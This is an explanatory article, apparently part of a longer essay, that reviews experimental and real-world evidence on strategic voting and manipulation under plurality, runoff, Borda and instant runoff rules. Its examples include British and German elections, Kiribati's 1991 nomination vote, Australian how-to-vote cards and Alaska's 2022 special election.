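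In a second experiment by Tal and colleagues, groups of three, five or seven people took turns to change their votes until the result settled or time ran out. Participants could see the current votes but not each other's preferences. Excluding those who always voted for their favourite or seemed to vote at random, people in the groups of five made the most profitable change available about 60% of the time, and kept their vote over 90% of the time when no change would help. So people recognise many simple opportunities when they can see the votes, although those who always voted for their favourite earned about as much on average. A change that would be profitable if the election ended immediately may not be after others respond.

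### Would practice and higher stakes help?

Most experiments last about an hour or less, so they might understate what experienced voters can do. In Van der Straeten and colleagues' experiment, participants became much more strategic over four plurality elections. They were probably learning about the race as well as the voting rule, because the announced results showed which candidates had a chance, and support gathered around two of them.

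Repeating an identical election gives a clearer test of whether people learn the rule. In Dellis and Kröger's experiment, participants saw the result of their first attempt and then voted again, with the three computerised ballots unchanged. The share of participants who submitted a best ballot rose from 49.2% to 53.5% under Borda and from 35.4% to 38.8% under instant runoff, though the instant runoff increase was not statistically significant at the 5% level. Participants changed their ballots more often under instant runoff (47% of the time, against 26% under Borda), but many changed a ballot that was already a best one. Those who had found a best ballot submitted one again 92% of the time under Borda and only 61% under instant runoff.

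More practice doesn't always help, even under a simple rule. Tal and colleagues found no significant difference between participants' first ten and last ten elections with polls. But they also describe an experiment by Bitan and colleagues in which people who knew one another's preferences learned to misreport over time under the Condorcet-consistent Kemeny-Young rule, though computer programs still did better.

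The small payments could have made people careless. Dellis and Kröger paid participants for only one of their 24 elections, chosen at random, so earning $10 more in one election was worth about 42 cents on average. Higher stakes might have led more people to work through the eliminations. But small stakes alone don't make people sincere, as the online elections show. The stakes are also small in a large real election, where a single vote has almost no chance of changing the result.

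Laboratory experiments may also encourage misreporting. In Kube and Puppe's control experiment, about a quarter of participants voted insincerely even though they knew nothing about the other voters. Several of their comments suggested that they wanted to do more than copy out their preferences because they had come to take part. Voters at a polling station may feel this urge less.

Voters may also care about expressing support for their favourite, a motive that experiments leave out when they pay participants according to which candidate wins. Baujard and Lebon (2022), in *Not-so-strategic voters*, studied people's actual preferences in an experiment held alongside the 2017 French presidential election, which used a two-round runoff. Insincere strategic votes made up less than 7% of the total. When voters had to choose between expressing their preference and influencing the result, only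 about a third voted strategically.

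## How much manipulation occurs in real elections?

Researchers can assign voters' preferences in a laboratory, but to count insincere ballots in a real election they have to estimate what each voter truly wanted. They also have to decide which voters to include. Under plurality, a voter whose favourite is one of the two leading candidates rarely has a reason to misreport, so a low share of insincere ballots may mean that voters are unwilling to misreport, or only that few of them had anything to gain.

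British surveys show how much this choice matters. Eggers and Vivyan (2019), in *Who votes more strategically?*, studied 24,923 voters at the general elections of 2005, 2010 and 2015, when each constituency elected one member by plurality. They treated each voter's 0-to-10 ratings of the parties as utilities, and estimated the chance of each possible tie from the constituency's actual result, allowing for as much uncertainty as pre-election forecasts had. They then calculated which vote would have given each person the highest expected utility.

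| | An insincere vote was better | A sincere vote was at least as good |
|---|---|---|
| Voters | 8,066 | 16,857 |
| Cast the best insincere vote | 3,124 | 586 |
| Share | 38.7% | 3.5% |

About 12.5% of all voters cast an insincere vote that raised their expected utility. A third of voters had such an opportunity, and 39% of them took it. That share rose to around half where the incentive was largest. The incentives were always tiny, since no voter could expect to improve the winner's rating by more than about 0.0008 points on the ten-point scale.

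Some of the opportunities for strategic voting were hard to recognise. In the Colne Valley constituency in 2010, the Conservatives won and Labour finished narrowly behind the Liberal Democrats. A Labour supporter who liked the Liberal Democrats almost as much as Labour was better off voting Liberal Democrat, but one who liked them hardly more than the Conservatives was better off voting Labour, which still had a chance. A researcher who classed everyone whose favourite came third as a potential strategic voter would have misjudged the second supporter.

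Older voters took opportunities to vote strategically more often than younger ones, and richer voters more often than poorer ones, while education made little difference. Eggers and Vivyan note that these gaps are smaller than those in turnout but add to them. The Munk School (2021) reports that Peter Loewen found richer and better-educated Canadians vote more strategically. Satterthwaite's worry that manipulation favours some voters over others therefore has some support even under plurality, where the main tactic is easy to understand.

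### Strategic voters who vote for their favourite

A voter who thinks strategically may still conclude that she should vote for her favourite. In *Inferring Strategic Voting*, Kawai and Watanabe (2013) call a voter strategic if she decides by considering the situations in which her vote would be pivotal, and call a vote misaligned if it goes to someone other than the voter's favourite. They estimate that between 63.4% and 84.9% of voters in Japanese general elections were strategic, but put misaligned voting at only 1.4% to 4.2%.

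Kawai and Watanabe had no survey of preferences, so they used the fact that a Japanese electoral district contains several municipalities, each with its own vote totals and population statistics. An earlier draft, *Inferring Strategic Voting* (Kawai and Watanabe 2010), illustrates the method with two liberal municipalities, one in a liberal district and one in a conservative district. Each district has a liberal, a centrist and a conservative candidate. If all voters were sincere, the two municipalities should vote alike. But if the liberal candidate has no chance in the conservative district, strategic liberals there will vote for the centrist, while those in the liberal district will stay with their favourite. The size of such differences across many districts indicates how many voters are strategic. The estimates are ranges because the model allows several outcomes for the same preferences.

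The method relies on the strong assumptions that all voters in a district share the same beliefs about which ties are likely and that nobody votes for her last choice, although a few participants in the online experiments did. If the model omits some other factor that makes similar municipalities vote differently, the effect of that factor could be counted as strategic voting.

Even a small share of misaligned votes can change the outcome in many seats. According to the draft, whose estimates differ somewhat from the published ones, 2.4% to 5.5% of voters cast misaligned votes. If everyone had voted sincerely, one party would have won an estimated 17 to 40 more of the 175 seats, and another 20 to 45 fewer. The effect was this large because many winning margins were narrow.

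### Two votes on one ballot paper

Germany's electoral system offers an unusual way to check voters' preferences, because each voter casts two votes. The list vote determines each party's share of seats, and the candidate vote helps elect a local member by plurality. A small party's supporter can safely give it her list vote, but a vote for its local candidate is usually wasted.

Spenkuch, in *On the Extent of Strategic Voting*, compares the votes for candidates who have no chance of winning with the list votes for their parties. Such a candidate's vote would rise by one point for each extra point of her party's list vote if all voters were sincere, and would stay at zero if all were strategic. The actual slope between these extremes gives the share of sincere voters. Spenkuch estimates that about 35% of voters abandon their favourite candidate when she has no chance of winning.

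This is close to the British figure of 39%, though the two methods have little in common. Both estimates could be wrong. A large-party supporter who gives her list vote to its small coalition partner would produce the same totals as a small-party supporter who deserts her party's local candidate. German voters also have less reason than British ones to care about the local result. *Strategic voting in German constituencies* (2008) explains that a local winner normally fills a seat her party would have had anyway, though it gives reasons why the local contest should still matter.

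Spenkuch (2018) later found in *Expressive vs. strategic voters* that the German data don't fit well with either the theory that people vote to affect the result or the theory that they vote to express support. Voters also didn't divide neatly into sincere and strategic types. The 35% is therefore better read as the rate at which voters deserted hopeless candidates than as the size of a fixed group who always vote tactically.

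In 2005, a candidate's death delayed the German federal election in one district until the results everywhere else were known. Because of a flaw in the electoral law, a party could gain a seat by receiving fewer votes there. Spenkuch's *Please don't vote for me* documents strategic voting by people who knew about this paradox. The circumstances had made the incentive public, whereas few voters would have discovered it on their own in an ordinary election.

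### Voters who think their party is winning

Misreporting was rare in the 2017 state election in Uttar Pradesh, India, which used plurality, but this had little to do with honesty or the voting rule. For *Why So Little Strategic Voting in India?*, Heath and Ziegfeld surveyed 3,647 people after they had voted but before the results came out. Heath and Ziegfeld counted a voter as strategic if she felt close to a party, expected it to finish below second place locally, and voted for a party she expected to finish first or second. At most 1.1% of respondents met this definition.

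About 93% of those with a preferred party thought it would win their constituency. Only about 38% of these predictions were correct, and a third of respondents expected a win for a party that came third or worse. Respondents' beliefs tracked the actual results only for parties other than their own.

Only 55 of the Indian respondents thought their party was out of contention, and 41 of them (75%) deserted it. This rate isn't directly comparable with the lower ones in Britain and Germany because the denominator is different. The Indian rate covers voters who believed their party couldn't win, while the German one covers voters whose candidate actually couldn't. Measured the German way, the Indian rate would be about 5% or less.

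Heath and Ziegfeld point out that Uttar Pradesh had almost no local polling and that nearly 80% of its seats had changed hands since the previous state election. Voters therefore had little evidence to correct their optimism. The timing of the survey may also have lowered the count, since people who had just deserted a party might say they felt close to the one they had voted for. Still, the result shows how a simple rule can go unmanipulated when voters misjudge the race. That protection could disappear if a newspaper started publishing reliable constituency polls. The 75% figure suggests that many voters would then be willing to switch, but it is based on 55 people, too few to estimate how many would.

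### Does a second round make voters sincere?

*Is there more strategic voting under plurality or majority runoff?* (2023), a conference paper by the political scientist Gabriela Aguirre Fernández, found that voters deserted weak candidates no less in the first round of a runoff than under plurality, and if anything more. This goes against a common argument for two-round elections, that people can vote for their favourite in the first round and choose between the leaders later. The paper used surveys of 74,063 people at 51 presidential elections in 20 countries between 1988 and 2021. The *International Political Science Review* published the journal version online in December 2025.

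Brazil's 2018 presidential election, which had 13 candidates in the first round, fits this pattern. In *Voter Beliefs and Strategic Voting in Two-Round Elections*, Plutowski, Weitz-Shapiro and Winters found that voters moved from weak candidates to strong ones at about the same rate as in single-round elections.

The first round still gives voters a reason to desert their favourite candidate, because only two candidates advance and the contest for second place can be close. But deserting a favourite doesn't always benefit the voter, so the survey results are consistent with the simulations in which two-round runoff was harder to manipulate than plurality. The surveys do show that voters don't necessarily cast fewer insincere ballots under a rule that gives them fewer opportunities to benefit from doing so.

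### Forty-one voters and a plan

A party leader can recognise an opportunity to manipulate on behalf of all the party's voters, who then only have to follow instructions. This happened in the Pacific republic of Kiribati in 1991, when its parliament used the Borda count to nominate candidates for president.

Each of the 41 members ranked four candidates, giving them 4, 3, 2 and 1 points in order of preference. The four with the highest totals went on to a national plurality election. Reilly (2002), in *Social Choice in the South Seas*, reproduces the full count from an analysis by Howard Van Trease.

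| Candidate | First places | Second | Third | Fourth | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teannaki | 16 | 1 | 0 | 11 | 78 |
| Teiwaki | 12 | 2 | 1 | 13 | 69 |
| Boanareke | 0 | 14 | 13 | 0 | 68 |
| Tinga | 0 | 11 | 13 | 4 | 63 |
| Tito | 10 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 53 |
| Bamatang | 0 | 9 | 1 | 3 | 32 |
| Teitiniman | 0 | 1 | 11 | 0 | 25 |
| Tentoa | 3 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 22 |

Teannaki was the government's main candidate, and Teiwaki was the choice of a group of independents. Their supporters agreed to swap lower rankings and keep out Tito, the leader of the opposition, and Tentoa, who led another group. The totals suggest that most government members ranked the candidates in the order Teannaki, Boanareke, Tinga, Teiwaki, and that most of the allied independents used the reverse order.

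Two such opposite ballots together give each of the four candidates 5 points. If all 28 members who put Teannaki or Teiwaki first had voted this way, split equally between the two ballots, each of their four candidates would have had 70 points. The other 13 members could have given a single rival at most 52. The alliance could therefore have filled every place on the national ballot whatever its opponents did. By the same arithmetic, 26 of the 41 members would have been enough.

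This power came from the lower rankings. If each member had cast a single vote and the top four had gone through, the alliance could not have excluded Tito. It would have needed four candidates with more votes than his ten, and it had only 28 votes to divide among them.

Boanareke and Tinga received no first-place votes. After their nomination they went back to their home islands, didn't campaign, and together received less than 10% of the national vote. Teannaki won the presidency. The exclusion of two popular leaders surprised many voters, and Van Trease questioned how long the public would tolerate the system. Kiribati stopped using it about a decade later.

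Nobody recorded the members' true rankings, and some government members may sincerely have liked Boanareke, a former minister. But sincere voting doesn't easily explain why the two groups gave high rankings to each other's minor candidates and almost none to the most popular opponents. Theory also predicts this tactic under Borda. Most participants in the laboratory committees missed it, but the members here didn't have to discover it individually.

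### How-to-vote cards in Australia

Australian parties try to coordinate far larger electorates. Elections to the federal House of Representatives use instant runoff, and party volunteers outside polling places hand out how-to-vote cards with a suggested ranking of all the candidates.

These cards are less powerful than the Kiribati plan because instant runoff doesn't reward burying. A party's supporters can use their lower rankings only to influence which rival benefits after their own candidate has lost. To manipulate the result in its supporters' interest, a party would usually have to tell them to put another party first, which few parties want to do. Two parties can instead use their cards to carry out a deal to recommend each other. A voter who follows such a card against her own preferences may help a candidate she likes less, while her party benefits in another seat.

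Some tactical recommendations have no effect on any count. Labor's how-to-vote cards generally put the United Australia Party second to last, but in central Queensland seats where Labor had done badly in 2019, they put it above the Greens. Crikey, an Australian news site, reported the decision and considered it to be of no practical importance. The order in which Labor ranks other parties matters only if its own candidate is eliminated.

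Many voters do not follow the cards. *Preference deals can decide the outcome of a seat in an election* (2025) reports full ballot data from seven seats at Victoria's 2022 state election. About 30% of Labor voters followed their party's card exactly, as did more than half of Liberal voters where the party staffed polling places. In surveys from 2016 and 2019, cited in a Parliament of Australia guide, almost half of Liberal voters said they had used a card, compared with under 5% of voters for the smaller One Nation party. An analysis in Crikey found that only 14.53% of ballots in the 2016 Senate election, which used a proportional system, followed the card of the party they ranked first.

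Even these figures overstate the cards' influence, because a voter whose ranking matches the card may have chosen it herself. Labor usually receives about 80% of the Greens' transferred votes, and this share hardly changes when the Greens refuse to recommend anyone. Berker and colleagues mention parties whose voters punished them for tactical cards, but voters can defeat a party's plan without punishing it, by ranking the candidates differently from the card.

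A party leader can therefore find a manipulation for people, but still has to get them to carry it out. In Kiribati, 28 politicians could negotiate and had something to gain from keeping their word, whereas an Australian party has to persuade tens of thousands of people with a leaflet. Compromising adds a conflict of interest, because the person best placed to recommend it is often the candidate whose supporters should abandon her.

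### Alaska, August 2022

That conflict arose in Alaska's special election for the US House, the state's first election under instant runoff. Mary Peltola, a Democrat, ran against two Republicans, Nick Begich and former governor Sarah Palin. The state published the ballot records, which show how many voters submitted each ranking.

| First choice | Ballots | Begich second | Palin second | Peltola second | No second choice |
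|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peltola | 75,799 | 47,407 | 4,645 | – | 23,747 |
| Palin | 58,973 | 34,049 | – | 3,652 | 21,272 |
| Begich | 53,810 | – | 27,053 | 15,467 | 11,290 |

Begich was eliminated first, and Peltola beat Palin by 91,266 votes to 86,026. But Begich was the Condorcet winner, since on these ballots he beats Peltola head-to-head by 87,859 to 79,451 and Palin by 101,217 to 63,618.

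If the ballots were sincere, the 34,049 voters who ranked Palin first, Begich second and Peltola last got their worst result. They could have elected Begich by compromising, that is, by ranking him first. He trailed Palin by 5,163 first-place votes, and each switch would have narrowed the gap by two, so 2,582 switches would have been enough. That is 7.6% of this group and 1.4% of everyone who voted. Begich would also have won if any larger number of them had switched, up to all 34,049.

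To see that compromising was worth considering, a Palin supporter had to judge that Begich was more likely than Palin to beat Peltola, but she didn't have to predict the order of elimination. This wasn't obvious from the evidence before the election. In the 48-candidate primary two months earlier, Palin had come first with 27%, well ahead of Begich on 19%, while Peltola had only 10%. Alaska also had no earlier instant runoff results to learn from.

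Polls could help, but the race was close. In a perfectly random sample of 1,000 voters, the standard error of Palin's lead over Begich would have been about 2.4 percentage points, and her true lead was 2.7. Such a poll would have wrongly put Begich ahead of Palin about 13% of the time, and Palin ahead of Peltola in the last round about 18% of the time. Real polls have other errors too. Voters could therefore have seen the opportunity as a reasonable bet at most, and Palin had no reason to point it out.

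The same three candidates ran again in November, along with a Libertarian, after the August ballots had become public. Palin still finished ahead of Begich, by about 26% to 23%, so her supporters hadn't moved to him in large numbers. They may not have realised that switching could help them, or they may have preferred to support her regardless. They also had less to gain by then, because Peltola, now the incumbent, won about 49% of first-choice votes.

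Alaska's August election was unusual. In the political ballot data that Durand studied, groups could manipulate instant runoff in under 4% of profiles. But the Alaska election shows that a vulnerable election can occur in practice, and that voters can miss an opportunity to manipulate the result even when only a small fraction of them would need to act.

### Rules with almost no electoral record

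Researchers can also use ballots from instant runoff elections to test other voting rules on real preferences. *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data* (2025) recounted 421 American elections from 2004 to 2023 under five versions of Borda. Compromise failures, in which some voters could have gained by ranking a less-preferred candidate higher, were more frequent than under instant runoff. Truncation failures, in which voters could have gained by leaving lower places blank, were also more frequent. A majority's favourite rarely or never lost, depending on the version.

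These recounts measure opportunities for manipulation, not what voters actually did. The voters filled in their ballots knowing that lower rankings could not hurt their favourite. Under Borda, lower rankings can hurt the favourite, and voters who understood this might have buried rivals or ranked only one candidate. Different candidates might also have run.

Surveys of plurality and runoff elections show how often people compromise but provide no evidence about burying, the main threat to minimax and several other Condorcet-consistent rules. No country elects its president or parliament by any of these rules. The evidence that ordinary voters would fail to manipulate minimax therefore comes from models and neural networks.

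Borda has a slightly longer record. Slovenia uses it to elect representatives of its Italian and Hungarian minorities, and Nauru has used a variant for its parliament since 1971. In Nauru a first place is worth 1 point, a second place 1/2, a third 1/3 and so on. With ten candidates, moving a rival from second place to last lowers that rival's score by 0.4 points. Under ordinary Borda, scaled to run from 1 to 0.1, it would lower the score by 0.8, so this form of burying is half as effective in Nauru.

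Reilly considers manipulation of Borda very unlikely in practice in mass elections, because voters would need so much information and coordination. Nauru is a weak test of that view. Most of its districts have only a few hundred voters, but it has no formal parties to organise them. By 2002, after about 12 national elections, Reilly knew of no evidence that strategic voting had damaged the system there, though there was also very little evidence to rule it out.
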